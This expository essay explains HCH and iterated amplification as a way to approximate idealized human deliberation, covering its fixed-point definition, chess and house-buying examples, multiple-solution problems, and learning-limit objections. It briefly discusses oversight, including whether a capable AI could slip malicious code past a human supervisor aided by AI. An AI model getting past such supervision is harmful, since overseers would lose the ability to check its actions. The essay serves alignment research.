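# HCH and Iterated Amplification as an Approximation of Idealized Human Deliberation

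## What HCH is and what it is meant to replace

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imagined process in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. Paul Christiano (2018) proposed it as a precise stand-in for what a person would conclude after careful reflection, in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a short post he first published in January 2016. Christiano works on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Nobody could run HCH exactly as he defined it, because it needs perfect copies of a human mind, so researchers treat it as a target. Iterated amplification, a training method Christiano also proposed, aims to produce an AI system whose answers come close to those the copies would reach together.

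### Reflection that nobody can observe

People's first answers to hard questions are often wrong. Someone who has to say on the spot whether a new law will lower rents would usually do better after a month of reading, arguing with economists and checking what happened elsewhere. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Owain Evans calls the resulting answer a "slow judgment", which takes a long time because the person reasons through many steps, thinks about how to reason, runs experiments and talks to experts.

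Some theorists take this to its limit by defining what someone should believe or want as what that person would conclude under much better conditions for thinking, with more time, more information, and fewer mistakes. This is called reflective idealization. One version appears in *Whose expected value?*, an essay on how members of the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as they can, should reason about uncertain benefits. Its principle of "Ideal Reflection" requires a person's expectations to match their best guess about what an ideal agent would expect.

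We can only guess what an ideal agent would conclude, since nobody has observed one. A person can reflect for a week and report back, but they can't reflect for ten thousand years, and it's not obvious what it would mean if they could. Christiano made this last point in the discussion under Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), a post about how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. He described HCH as a way of giving the vague phrase "a human thinking 10,000 years" a definite meaning.

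The missing answer is a practical problem for AI developers, because training a system requires some signal of how well it did. Rafael Harth's *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* contrasts two cases. Anyone can see who won a game of Go, even when the winner plays far better than any human. But if a system makes long-term economic decisions, the results arrive years later, too late for training. Someone has to estimate in advance how good each decision is, which gets harder once the system is more capable than the person judging it. In an early essay, *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano wrote that he would like to have a function that returns the right answer to any question. A developer could ask this function "What should the machine do?" and build a machine that does whatever the function returns. HCH is his attempt to say what "the right answer" could mean here.

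### The definition

Christiano defines HCH by imagining a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So when Hugh types in a question, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who has the same machine and can consult further copies, and so on. These consultations form a tree, with Hugh at the top, the copies he consults below him, and the copies they consult below them.

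Christiano called this the best way he knew, "for now", to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, and he added that it had plenty of problems. His early essay uses the term "considered judgment" for the same thing and fills in the working conditions. A person receives a question as a computer file and has a few days to write an answer. They may write programs, run experiments or talk to a friend. They may also put any other question to an oracle, which immediately returns whatever they would have concluded about that question by the same procedure. (Formally, this makes considered judgment a fixed point, a way of answering that the procedure leaves unchanged.)

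The definition looks circular, and in the comments under Christiano's post Richard Kennaway asked how the process stops. If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, then the copy also asks the machine, and nobody does any work. Vaniver, another commenter, agreed that this strategy fails and described one that works. Hugh answers a question himself if he can, and if it is too complicated, he splits it into smaller questions, puts each to the machine, and combines the replies. Vaniver's example is a mathematical conjecture. The top copy can't prove it but sees that he could if he had three lemmas, so he asks for a proof of each. The copy working on the first lemma finds that he needs three smaller lemmas. The copy given the smallest of these sees a proof right away and sends it back up. A copy who gets stuck can report that instead.

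Kennaway still doubted that anything had been gained. He argued that Hugh does all the work in the end, so the machine can at best return the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, only faster. Kennaway meant this as a complaint, but it's close to what Christiano hopes for. As Harth explains, time freezes for each copy while the copies below it work, so every reply seems to arrive instantly. Hugh can spend one afternoon on a question and still draw on more hours of thought than his whole life contains. People disagree about whether the result is the answer he would have reached alone, given all those hours.

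HCH is a family of processes with two parameters, which Harth gave in a later comment on the post as the human *h* and the time *t* that each copy has to think. Both strongly affect the quality of its answers. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano imagines asking a four-year-old about political economy. Unlimited copies of the child would probably do no better than the child's first reaction, because a four-year-old doesn't know to ask things like "How should I approach this question?" An adult with only a few seconds per question would also do badly, because they would have no time to use the replies.

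Any version that one could actually write down also needs a limit on how many questions each copy may ask, *b*, and a number of levels, *d*. Harth notes that people usually take the depth to be infinite, but finite cases are easier to think about. If every copy uses all its questions, the number of copies is

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^(*d*−1).

Another commenter, cousin_it, asked Christiano for the hardest problem he could imagine solving with a ten-level tree in which each copy has one day and can ask ten questions. Counting the top copy as the first level, that comes to 1,111,111,111 copies and about three million years of thought. Christiano guessed that such a tree could get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if copies could refer each other to earlier work. He said it was hard to know and most people were less optimistic. In reply, cousin_it said that one day isn't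 even enough to become fluent in calculus.

Christiano's condition about earlier work distinguishes two versions of HCH. In weak HCH, copies exchange only self-contained questions and answers, and a copy is gone after answering. In strong HCH, a message can also contain pointers to other copies or conversations. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organization that ran experiments on Christiano's ideas, shows how the pointers work. A person who sends a message to a copy gets back a reply and a new pointer to that copy, which now remembers the exchange. They can use the new pointer to ask a follow-up question, or pass it to someone else. The old pointer still works, so they can also return to the copy as it was before the exchange and ask something different.

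### Buying a house with 22,101 copies

Cotra gave the most concrete picture of the tree in a comment in the 2021 discussion. She imagined deciding where to buy a house. She would consider hundreds of cities, dozens of neighbourhoods in each city, and dozens of important features of each neighbourhood, such as safety, walkability, things to do and price per square foot. Given a very long time, she would look into each neighbourhood in turn and pick the best, but if she had many clones, she could have each one examine one feature of one neighbourhood.

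Suppose, for simplicity, that there are 100 cities, each with 20 neighbourhoods, and 10 features to check in each neighbourhood. Questions travel down the tree and reports travel back up.

| Copies | Number | Question each one receives | What each one works from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | Where should I buy a house? | 100 city reports |
| City | 100 | Which neighbourhood in this city would suit me best? | 20 neighbourhood reports |
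| Neighbourhood | 2,000 | How well would this neighbourhood suit me? | 10 feature reports |
| Feature | 20,000 | How good is this neighbourhood on this one feature? | Prices, maps, crime figures, a walk around |

Copies at the lowest level write 20,000 reports. Each neighbourhood copy reads ten of them and writes one overall judgment. Each city copy reads twenty of those judgments and sends up its favourite with the reasons. The top copy reads a hundred recommendations and chooses. If each copy works for an hour, the tree uses 22,101 hours, more than ten years of full-time work.

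An hour gives the top copy only 36 seconds per city. Cotra's own version avoids this problem by leaving out the city level and running a knockout tournament, in which each copy compares only two candidates and passes the winner up. For 2,000 neighbourhoods, that takes 1,999 comparisons in eleven rounds. In either arrangement, the top copy never sees most of what the others found, because a fact about one street reaches her only if every copy on the way up chose to pass it on.

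House-hunting suits the tree unusually well. A copy can look up crime figures for one neighbourhood without knowing anything about the other 1,999, and because every copy is the same person, each already knows what "things to do" means to her. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that Cotra was basically assuming that problems factor. Cotra agreed and said that for supervising an AI system, the assumption is that the question "How good is the AI's proposed action?" breaks down into questions of manageable size.

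This is the decomposition assumption, which much of the literature calls the factored cognition hypothesis. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes a project to test whether people can answer difficult questions by dividing the thinking into small pieces for individuals "who don't know the big picture". In Harth's guide, the splitting continues until a smart person can answer each remaining question in 15 minutes. It's easy to see how this would work for a list of neighbourhoods, but much less clear for questions like whether to have children or whether a new theory in physics is on the right track, where a large part of the work is finding out what the smaller questions are.

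### Two comparisons

A tree of 22,101 copies of a house-buyer can't be built directly, so iterated amplification tries to approximate it with a trained model. The version Harth describes starts with a person, Hannah, and a model trained to imitate her answers. The model is a little worse than Hannah but answers in milliseconds questions that would take her hours. In the amplification step, Hannah answers harder questions by consulting the model many times, which should give better answers than either would give alone. In the distillation step, developers train a new fast model to reproduce the answers Hannah gives with the model's help. Hannah then uses the new model, and the cycle repeats. Each round in effect adds a level to the tree, because the newest model imitates Hannah consulting a model that imitates Hannah. How well the method works depends on how closely each new model reproduces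 the answers it was trained on.

The discussion under Cotra's post also produced the clearest statement of what would have to be true for this to work. Wentworth had compared supervising an AI system to a business owner working with a lawyer. The owner knows what they want but knows no law, and the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. Wentworth expected such a pair to draw up a worse contract, in most cases, than an owner who is also an expert in contracts. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do just as well as the expert, and that iterated amplification hoped to provide something similar. Wentworth objected that iterated amplification adds people and doesn't give anyone more time. Shah conceded that he had been speaking loosely. He found it easiest, he said, to begin with the benefits of one human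 thinking for a long time and then to ask two things in order:

- Does HCH get the same benefits as a human thinking for a long time?
- Does iterated amplification get the same benefits as HCH?

Training might be unable to approximate the tree even if the tree is an excellent substitute for long reflection. It might also faithfully reproduce a tree that is a poor substitute.

Wentworth saw no reason to answer yes to the first question. He likened HCH to an infinite bureaucracy, in which each person has underlings who think for a short time and have underlings of their own. The total hours may be enormous, but no one person thinks for long. Shah replied that the tree doesn't literally have to match one person's long reflection. The argument for safety needs only something like the claim that a large team of non-experts, all copies of one another, could together be as capable as an expert.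 Wentworth thought this made more sense. But it is a considerably weaker claim, since a team can match an expert's results without reasoning anything like one person would over many years. It may be enough for someone who wants good contracts, but it isn't enough for someone who wants HCH to *define* what a person would conclude on reflection.

Long reflection is supposed to provide more than ability. Christiano pointed out in the same thread that people tend to presume someone who thinks for a long time is still on their own side at the end. This presumption needs justification for HCH, and he added that it would also need justification for a human who somehow lived for ten thousand years.

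The answer to the second question is no in at least some cases. Harth gives the example of chess, which a tree of unlimited size can play perfectly because the copies can divide every possible continuation among themselves and check them all. A model that has to answer in milliseconds can't do that, however well its developers train it. It can get closer to the tree's performance only where a shortcut reaches the same answer with less work. Christiano's definitions include a similar limit. Alongside the ideal, he defined versions that someone could build, such as a prediction algorithm that repeatedly predicts what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. Such a system can't be more capable than the underlying algorithm, and he wrote that he didn't know whether it would be as capable.

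### Definition, scheme or computer

People who argue about HCH sometimes judge it by different standards. Adam Shimi distinguishes three ways of interpreting it.

One can read HCH as a definition of considered judgment. We have no independent example of considered judgment to check the definition against, so the test is whether it fits people's intuitions about the idea. Shimi suggests that such a judgment should take in many perspectives on a question and shouldn't change unless new information arrives. A definition can fail this test even if the process produces excellent answers. In an argument Shimi cites, Joe Collman points out that if the person in the tree is altruistic and the stakes are high, they may decide that the most useful thing to send back is a cure for some cancer, whatever the question was. The cure would be valuable, but it would not be a judgment about the question.

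One can also read HCH as an intermediate alignment scheme, halfway between a philosophical ideal and a training method. Shimi compares it with coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal to define what people want as what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. That proposal includes no guidance on how to build anything, whereas HCH has a structure that engineers can try to imitate. On this reading, people assume that the tree's answers are the ones they want, and they ask how closely a real system can approximate the tree and what that would require. Shimi places Ought's experiments in this category and warns against treating them as evidence on whether the tree's answers are aligned with the person.

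The remaining possibility is to treat HCH as a model of computation, like the Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that underlies much of computer science. Nobody can specify a human formally, so theorists replace the person with something they can specify, such as an arbitrary algorithm that runs within a fixed time limit, and prove which problems a tree of such algorithms could solve. The proofs are exact, but they apply to people only to the extent that a careful person with a day to think resembles the algorithm.

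## The case for HCH as a definition of considered judgment

Christiano first tried to define a person's considered judgment in April 2012, almost four years before he introduced HCH. He imagined one person thinking for an extremely long time. With HCH, he hoped to get the same kind of answer from many copies of that person, each thinking for only a few days, so that a real person could carry out any single step.

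### From centuries of thought to a few days

The 2012 proposal was about how to choose a goal for a powerful AI system that will pursue whatever goal its designer writes into it. Nobody can write down everything they care about, but the designer could describe a process that would work it out, and tell the system to pursue whatever the process recommends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* contains a very short version, in which the value of a possible world is the rating the designer would give it after reflecting under ideal conditions.

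This leaves open what ideal reflection is. Christiano (2012) tried to define it mathematically in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. *Superintelligence 21*, a study guide to part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarizes his method. Researchers collect high-resolution data about a real person and model them as the simplest mathematical system that matches the data. This virtual person gets a large amount of computing power, can copy themselves, and eventually reports what they value. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay on Bostrom's book, describes the virtual person spending centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. The essay compares the result to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which has an exact value that is very hard to calculate. An AI system with such a goal would have to act on its best guess.

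Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He didn't think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

Readers found several weaknesses in *formalizing value extrapolation*. In the comments on the LessWrong version, one person pointed out that the scheme would fail with a village fool and asked how anyone could know that a given person was intelligent enough. Another worried that the AI might use up the universe doing the calculation. A reply titled *extrapolating values without outsourcing* argued that Christiano had really formalized a safe way to outsource the problem to simulated humans. This criticism is accurate and also applies to HCH, because in both proposals Christiano specifies the working conditions and leaves the hard thinking to the person.

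Christiano later said that newer ideas had mostly replaced the simulated brain. He thought the more important part was "explicit" extrapolation, which means finding out what someone values by seeing what they would do in a favourable environment. He came to want an environment closer to ordinary life, partly because people in conditions very unlike ours might reach bad conclusions, and because an AI system might be unable to reason about such an abstract definition even if it were capable enough to acquire power. He also wanted developers to be able to train a system on the same kind of problem it would face later, and nobody can collect training examples that take centuries to produce.

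Using a real person also avoids some awkward choices. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of whether a virtual person should get hungry. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, but the capacity to go hungry may be part of what makes people care about others. Whoever builds the model has to decide, and the decision could affect what the virtual person ends up valuing. The choice doesn't arise with a real person, who can eat as usual while working on a question for two days.

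Christiano also considered relying directly on a person's ratings. *Superintelligence 21* includes his description of Arthur, an agent that takes whichever action Hugh would rate most highly after considering it at length. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if Hugh is wrong. Arthur is only as useful as Hugh's judgment, so Christiano needed a way to improve that judgment using steps Hugh could actually take.

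### An answer that further reflection leaves unchanged

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano writes *J* for a function that takes a question and immediately returns an answer, where the question and answer are each computer files of at most one gigabyte. For now, *J* can be any such function, even a very bad one. A person receives a question *Q*, works on it for a few days with access to *J*, and writes an answer, which Christiano calls R[*Q*, *J*]. The answer also depends on the person and their surroundings, which Christiano holds fixed, as if the same few days were replayed for each question.

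Repeating this for every possible question turns *J* into a new function, R[*J*]. If *J* returns "I don't know" to everything, R[*J*] gives the person's unaided answers. If *J* gives those unaided answers, R[*J*] gives the answers of a person who can consult a copy who has already spent a few days on each smaller question. Christiano thinks of R[*J*] as an improved *J*, since a person who can call *J* as often as they like should do at least as well as *J* alone. He says that *J* reflects the person's considered judgment when this step changes nothing:

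*J* = R[*J*].

He calls this a reflective equilibrium. For every question, *J* already returns what the person would write after consulting *J*.

It isn't obvious that any function meets this condition. Suppose the question is "Will *J* answer 'no' to this question?" The person looks up *J*'s answer and reports the truth, so they write "yes" if *J* returns "no" and "no" if *J* returns "yes". A random answer can meet the condition even though no definite answer does. Let *p* be the probability that *J* returns "yes". The person then writes "yes" with probability 1 − *p*, so the condition becomes *p* = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 1/2. Christiano's essay assumes a prediction algorithm that handles a similar puzzle the same way. When someone asks it to predict what it won't predict, it treats all the options as equally likely.

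Christiano cites Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a randomized solution always exists. With a single yes-or-no question, one can plot the probability that the person writes "yes" against the probability *p* that *J* returns "yes". Both lie between 0 and 1, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal where the two are equal and ends on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and any meeting point is a solution.

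Brouwer's theorem extends this to any finite number of dimensions. It guarantees that a continuous function (one without jumps) from a closed, bounded and convex region into itself maps at least one point to itself. Here each point is a complete description of *J*, which lists the probability of every possible answer to every possible question. The list is very long but finite, because the files have a maximum size. The region is convex because a mixture of two such lists is another valid list. The function has no jumps because a person can consult *J* only a limited number of times in a few days, so a tiny change in *J*'s probabilities makes only a small change in the probabilities of what they write.

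The theorem doesn't show that the solution is good. Someone who answered "blue" to every question, without consulting *J*, would also have a reflective equilibrium. Christiano accepts that the solution's quality depends on how the person works. He is optimistic because he thinks that at least one good strategy exists and that people can find it.

### Chess by induction

His clearest example is the question of whether White can force a win from a given chess position. Suppose each question also states how many turns remain, counting each player's move as one turn, and that White fails to win if the turns run out.

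If no turns remain, the person looks at the board and reports whether Black is in checkmate. Anyone who knows the rules can get this right.

Now suppose *J* is right about every position with *n* turns left, and the person receives a position with *n* + 1. If the game has already ended, they report the result. Otherwise they list the legal moves and ask *J* about the position each one leads to. When it is White's turn, they answer "yes" if at least one reply is "yes", because White can choose that move. When it is Black's turn, they answer "yes" only if every reply is "yes", because Black can choose any move that gets a "no". These replies all concern positions with *n* turns left, so they are correct, and so is the person's answer. Since *J* is right with no turns left, it is right with one, then with two, and so on for any number.

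For example, suppose three turns remain and White has two possible moves. If White moves the rook, Black has two replies, and White can give checkmate after only one of them, so the copy looking at that position answers "no". If White moves the queen, Black has one legal reply, after which White can give checkmate, so the copy looking at that position answers "yes". The top copy receives one "no" and one "yes" and answers "yes", and none of the copies had to look more than one move ahead.

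A typical position has around thirty legal moves, so each copy asks about thirty questions. This takes each copy an hour or two, however many turns are left in the game, but the number of copies grows by a factor of about thirty with each additional turn. A single player checking all the positions would never finish.

Each person in this tree only has to know the rules of chess and avoid mistakes, which a careful beginner can do. The example therefore supports Christiano's claim that short steps can add up to an answer no one could reach in a lifetime. It is weaker evidence about questions where nobody can list all the possible moves.

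### Other ways to use unlimited help

Christiano concedes that most questions don't break down so easily, but he thinks considering every intermediate question would still be very powerful for a messy one like "How could I best get to the moon?" If a person can reliably tell which of two proposals is better, they can split all possible proposals into two groups, ask for the best in each, and compare the winners. The groups can be crude, such as proposals that start with the letter "a", or sensible, such as proposals that use the same energy source. A person can search for flaws in a design in the same way.

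He also describes a shortcut in which the person finds the best proposal they can, then asks *J* the original question and keeps whichever proposal is better. If they find the best possible proposal unaided with probability *e*, and *J* returns it with probability *p*, they end up with it with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*. At a reflective equilibrium this has to equal *p*. If *e* is greater than zero, even one in a million, the only solution is *p* = 1, so *J* is certain to return the best proposal.

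Christiano calls this shortcut dangerous. The calculation assumes that the person can always recognize the better proposal. If one false argument is so convincing that they prefer it to everything else, then by the same calculation *J* is certain to return it. Exhaustive search carries a similar risk, because it covers every possible answer, including the most misleading ones.

The person can also ask how best to approach a problem, which experiments are most relevant, or what considerations they have missed. They can carry out long calculations too. If a computer program needs no more than a gigabyte of memory, the person can advance it by one step, write down the new state of the memory and ask *J* what the program will eventually produce from there. A program with a billion steps needs a billion copies of the person, each doing one step. Christiano expects these techniques together to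 produce a theory of physics as good as today's, and to anticipate many future discoveries. He gives no worked example for physics, but argues that a person could consider every possible theory and think through each consideration in unlimited detail, though they would still have to recognize the better of two theories.

All this depends on mistakes not accumulating. Christiano suggests that before each step, a person could ask whether it might introduce an error and how to reduce that risk. They could repeat comparisons in different ways, or ask whether looking at a particular answer would mislead them. They could also go extremely slowly, dividing the work among many more questions. He compares this to computing with unreliable parts, where success depends on whether each round of checking removes more errors than it adds.

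In chess, for example, suppose White has thirty moves, none of which wins, and *J* has a 1% chance of wrongly answering "yes" about each. One wrong "yes" is enough to mislead the person, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. If the person asks about each move three times and takes the majority answer, the error rate per move falls to about 0.03%, and the chance of being misled falls to about 0.9%. This is slightly below the original 1%, so the errors no longer grow on their way up the tree.

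That calculation assumes the errors are independent. Repetition helps with slips of attention, but copies of one person share that person's false beliefs, so they will repeat the mistakes those beliefs cause. Checking a result in different ways, as Christiano suggests, should catch some of these shared mistakes, but not those caused by a belief that affects every way of checking.

### More than one solution

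The condition *J* = R[*J*] can have many solutions, even after one has chosen the person and their working conditions. In the simplest case, the person answers a question by copying whatever the machine returns. If the machine returns "yes" with probability *p*, so does the person, and the condition becomes *p* = *p*, which is satisfied by "yes", "no" and every random mixture of the two. A sensible person might well copy the machine, since they have reason to trust their considered judgment over their first impression.

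Chess has the same problem if the questions leave out the number of turns remaining. Players can return to an earlier position, so a chain of questions can lead back to its first question. Christiano notes that a person who overlooks this could assign any value to such a position, when the right answer is a draw.

He also describes a more worrying solution. Suppose anyone who reads the answer *V* responds to their own question with *V*. If *J* returns *V* to every question, and the person always consults *J* before writing anything, then they always write *V*. The condition holds perfectly, but the person's "considered judgment" about everything is an answer that copies itself like a virus.

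Christiano thought such an extreme outcome was unlikely, because a person can answer some questions directly and probably wouldn't write a complicated virus in reply to "What is two plus two?" It's also unclear whether any text could have this effect on a reader. But he thought a less perfect version could still spread through a network of related questions. When the commenter cousin_it raised the same possibility under *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano agreed that HCH can have a class of solutions. He said that if one of them is bad, somebody has to rule it out, and he wouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer".

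Richard Kennaway suggested a rule in the same comments that would help here. Hugh would ask the machine only questions "smaller" than the one he is working on. Suppose every question has a whole-number size, starting from 0, and the person consults *J* only about smaller questions. If two functions, *J* and *K*, both satisfy the condition, they must agree on every question of size 0, because the person answers those without help. They must then agree on every question of size 1, because the person answers those using only replies on which *J* and *K* agree. The same argument works for each larger size, so *J* and *K* are the same function.

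Mathematicians call such a set of questions well-founded. The rule stops *V* from sustaining itself, because the copies at the bottom of the tree never read anyone else's answers. *V* could still appear if one of those copies thought of it independently, so a unique solution isn't necessarily a good one. The rule also forbids Christiano's shortcut of asking *J* the original question again.

A simple way to make questions smaller is to attach a limit on how many more levels of copies may follow, and lower it by one at each level. The tree then has a fixed number of levels, so it always has a single solution. For chess, the limit stops affecting the answer once it exceeds the length of the longest possible game, but for some questions it matters however high it is set. If the bottom copy guesses "no" to the earlier question "Will *J* answer 'no' to this question?", the copy above it writes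 "yes", the next one writes "no", and so on, so the top copy's answer depends more on whether the number of levels is odd or even than on the person.

Christiano preferred to rely on scrutiny, which he expected could catch any plausible malignant answer if the copies were careful enough. If scrutiny couldn't do this, he wrote, people would want to concentrate on well-founded questions. Well-founded questions seem like the safer default for a definition, because the copies doing the scrutinizing are part of the process that needs checking.

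### Guarded people and capable systems

Christiano also questioned whether adults are capable enough to overcome their own limits with unlimited help, since a four-year-old wouldn't be. He thought there was a good chance that they are, and that even if they aren't, considered judgment would probably be much wiser than ordinary judgment. He was less troubled that reflection can't reveal the exact mass of Mars to someone without measurements. If a machine asks what it should do and the answer depends on such a fact, the right reply may be that it should run an experiment.

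In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano hoped that systems built to imitate the process would be as capable as the AI technology inside them and would also reflect the person's enlightened judgment. He described a conflict between these goals, because a more guarded person makes the system more likely to serve their interests but less capable. He left open whether a prudent person could achieve both.

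A copy who rejects every argument they can't check in full within a day is hard to manipulate, and *V* would probably fail to influence them. But they would also reject a correct result from a new branch of mathematics if the background took a month to learn. A more trusting copy could use the result, but would have to accept other conclusions on trust too.

Chess avoids this conflict because the copies send each other only positions and one-word replies, which leaves little room for manipulation. Questions about physics or ethics need replies that contain arguments. Christiano's best example therefore doesn't cover the questions for which people most want a definition of considered judgment.

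### Matching an expert instead

By 2021, several people who discussed HCH were relying on weaker claims about it. Rohin Shah's argument about contracts required only that a team of, say, 2¹⁰⁰ copies of the business owner could match an expert. He used the idea that a team could mimic one person's long reflection mostly to make this seem plausible. Ajeya Cotra said she thought of HCH in terms of its role in a larger plan, as something that could provide the benefits of long thought but might not. Christiano held that HCH is like a human thinking for a long time "if all goes well", and that nobody knew whether it would.

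Adam Shimi pointed out in the same discussion that the stronger claim does appear in Christiano's original writing. He also explained that the claim needs an argument because HCH is a specific procedure, and it is an open question whether its answers match the decision a person would make after long thought. Someone can stipulate that coherent extrapolated volition gives that decision, because its proponents describe it that way.

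The weaker claim still requires the copies to be as capable as an expert and to keep the owner's aims. If HCH defines what the owner wants on reflection, the tree can't be wrong about those aims. Without that definition, someone has to show that 2¹⁰⁰ copies exchanging messages are still trying to write the contract the owner wants.

Giving up the definition also means losing a standard for settling disagreements. Suppose the tree recommends that the owner sell the company, and the owner objects. If HCH defines considered judgment, the owner is mistaken about what they would conclude on reflection. If the tree is only as capable as an expert, its advice may be wrong. The loss matters less for contracts, because lawyers can judge whether a contract is good, but no comparable expert can judge whether someone should have children or how much weight they should give to people who will live centuries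 from now.

In return, the weaker claim makes multiple solutions less of a problem, because someone who only needs a good contract can accept any of several, while a definition has to pick out one answer.

Christiano came to rely less on HCH. After moving from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center (Filan 2021), he returned to indirect normativity as part of a project on getting AI systems to report what they know. The new version relied on people living in the real world, protected by AI systems, who would say what they wanted their own future to look like. They could hand the question over to a process that predicts hypothetical humans, but the proposal didn't require it. Christiano wanted everyone involved to be as similar as possible to people who would really exist, because he worried about relying on "very alien humans".

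He doubted that the strongest form of this proposal could work either. People might become wiser and realize that something in their past had gone wrong. They might keep quiet about it, because if they reported it, the AI would choose a different course and they would never exist.

In a later discussion of Superalignment, a research effort that OpenAI announced in 2023, a participant quoted Christiano as saying that an approach "doesn't depend on goodness of HCH". The approach relied instead on claims about whether teams of weaker AI agents could defend against stronger ones. The person answering for OpenAI wasn't entirely sure what Christiano meant, but took the underlying question to be whether a capable agent could get malicious code past a motivated human supervisor helped by a similarly capable AI. Researchers can test that on real code without first settling what people would conclude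 after long reflection.

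## The objection that short-lived copies cannot replace one person who learns

Someone new to physics works through every calculation line by line. After ten years of study, they can often tell that an answer is wrong before they know why. Copies in HCH don't have time to change like this, because each one starts with the same memories and stops after a few days at most. So even if the tree contains millions of years of thought, it may never contain an experienced physicist.

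### Three million years, one day at a time

Christiano guessed that a ten-level tree might get from no calculus to general relativity. In reply, cousin_it objected that one day is too short even for calculus, and asked him to describe a typical day for the people at each level. The thread ends without an answer.

With ten questions and one day per copy, the tree has plenty of total effort, about three million years. Leibniz's first paper on calculus in 1684 and Einstein's general theory of relativity in 1915 were 231 years apart. Ten thousand people working full time on the relevant mathematics and physics throughout that period would have put in fewer hours than the tree.

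More total effort doesn't help, though, if the work has to happen in order. *A note about differential technological development*, an essay on the pace of alignment research, distinguishes work that many people can do at once from work that must be done in sequence. A field that must rethink its approach three times will struggle to do so in five years, however many people join it.

How much of the tree's work can build on earlier work depends on how the copies ask their questions. If each copy sends all ten questions together, the longest chain of dependent work runs from the top copy to one at the bottom and back up, so it passes through ten copies and contains at most ten days of thought. If each copy instead waits for each reply before deciding what to ask next, its second question can depend on all the work done below the first, and the chain can run through every copy in the tree.

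There are also cases in between. If copies ask their questions in *k* rounds, the longest chain in a tree with *d* levels is one day of the top copy's work plus *k* times the longest chain in a tree with one level fewer:

L(*d*) = 1 + *k* × L(*d* − 1), with L(1) = 1.

For ten levels, this gives the following.

| How each copy asks its ten questions | Longest chain of dependent work |
|---|---|
| All at once | 10 days |
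| In two rounds | 1,023 days, or 2.8 years |
| In three rounds | 29,524 days, or 81 years |
| One at a time | 1,111,111,111 days, or 3 million years |

Three rounds are enough for a chain as long as a human life, so the tighter limit is how much passes along the chain. One copy's work reaches the next only through a message, which the first must write and the second must understand before their time runs out. Ought points out the same condition for a simpler arrangement, in which people work on a problem one after another and each leaves notes for a successor.

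A person who reads 250 words a minute can read 120,000 words in an eight-hour day, about the length of a 400-page novel. A copy who spends the whole day reading has no time left to use what they have read.

### What a newcomer can learn in a day

Reading is also much faster than learning. In *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* (2017), a short story that people on both sides of the HCH debate have discussed, an alchemist asks a soldier how long he would have to study before he could build a castle. The soldier guesses ten or twenty years. The alchemist points out that the great books on architecture have only five hundred or a thousand pages, and offers to let him carry one while he builds. The soldier sees that this wouldn't help, because he wouldn't know what to consider when building a wall and would have to search the whole book each time.

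The soldier also knows Caesar's histories almost by heart, but he isn't as good a general as Caesar. Caesar could glance at a battlefield and see which lines were about to break, and he couldn't put that ability into a book. A copy who receives a perfect calculus textbook from the copies below is in the soldier's position. The copy can look up every rule and still fail to notice that a question about planetary orbits calls for one of them.

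The story includes a calculation that applies directly to the tree. The alchemist imagines a science that students learn ten times as fast as their masters discovered it, and in which nobody can add anything until they have learned everything already discovered. The first master does 70 years of research. A student learns this in 7 years and has 63 left, for a total of 133. The next student needs 13.3 years to catch up and has 56.7 left, for a total of about 190. (The story gives 200 because of a subtraction error.) Each generation adds less than the one before, and the total approaches 700 years but never reaches it.

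In general, let *T* be the length of a working life and *r* how many times faster people learn than they discover. When the field contains *K* years of research, a student spends *K*/*r* years catching up and has *T* − *K*/*r* left. That reaches zero when

*K* = *r* × *T*.

If *r* = 10, the limit is 700 years for copies that live 70 years and ten days for copies that live one day. Adding more copies doesn't change the limit, because the formula doesn't include the number of copies.

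Ten may be too low for *r*. A physics student today gets from calculus to general relativity in perhaps five years, about 46 times faster than the 231 years the discoveries took. That ratio would raise the limit for one-day lives to 46 days. The true ratio is probably higher, since many people worked during those 231 years. But even counting those years as one person's work, a copy would have to learn more than 84,000 times faster than that person discovered to catch up within a day.

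All this assumes that each contributor has to master the whole field. The alchemist admits that architecture doesn't require this, because one person can work on walls while another works on windows. If each contributor needs only a fraction *f* of what others have discovered, catching up takes *f* × *K*/*r*, and the limit becomes *r* × *T*/*f*. For one-day lives and *r* = 10, the limit is 1,000 days if *f* is 1/100 and about 270 years if *f* is 1/10,000.

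The limit disappears if the amount each person needs to know doesn't grow with the field and takes less than a day to learn. Chess is like this, because a copy only needs the rules, the position and the replies about the next positions. Much of the disagreement about HCH is therefore over how much of a subject one person has to hold in mind to take the next step.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, imagined copies who start the day knowing only arithmetic and can understand algebra by the end of it. He asked how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. The method uses second derivatives, which describe how quickly a slope changes, without building the enormous table needed to list them all. Someone without calculus can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but Yudkowsky knew of no everyday analogy that would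 explain the whole method well enough for an engineer to use it.

Yudkowsky suspected that the copies could match one person who learns only by carrying out the steps of some larger program without understanding it, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. They would then be unable to tell whether the program was using its discoveries for good or ill. He was happier with a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos, so much of his doubt came from the one-day limit. Christiano needs the copies' lives to be short because developers couldn't collect enough training examples if each one took a person a month.

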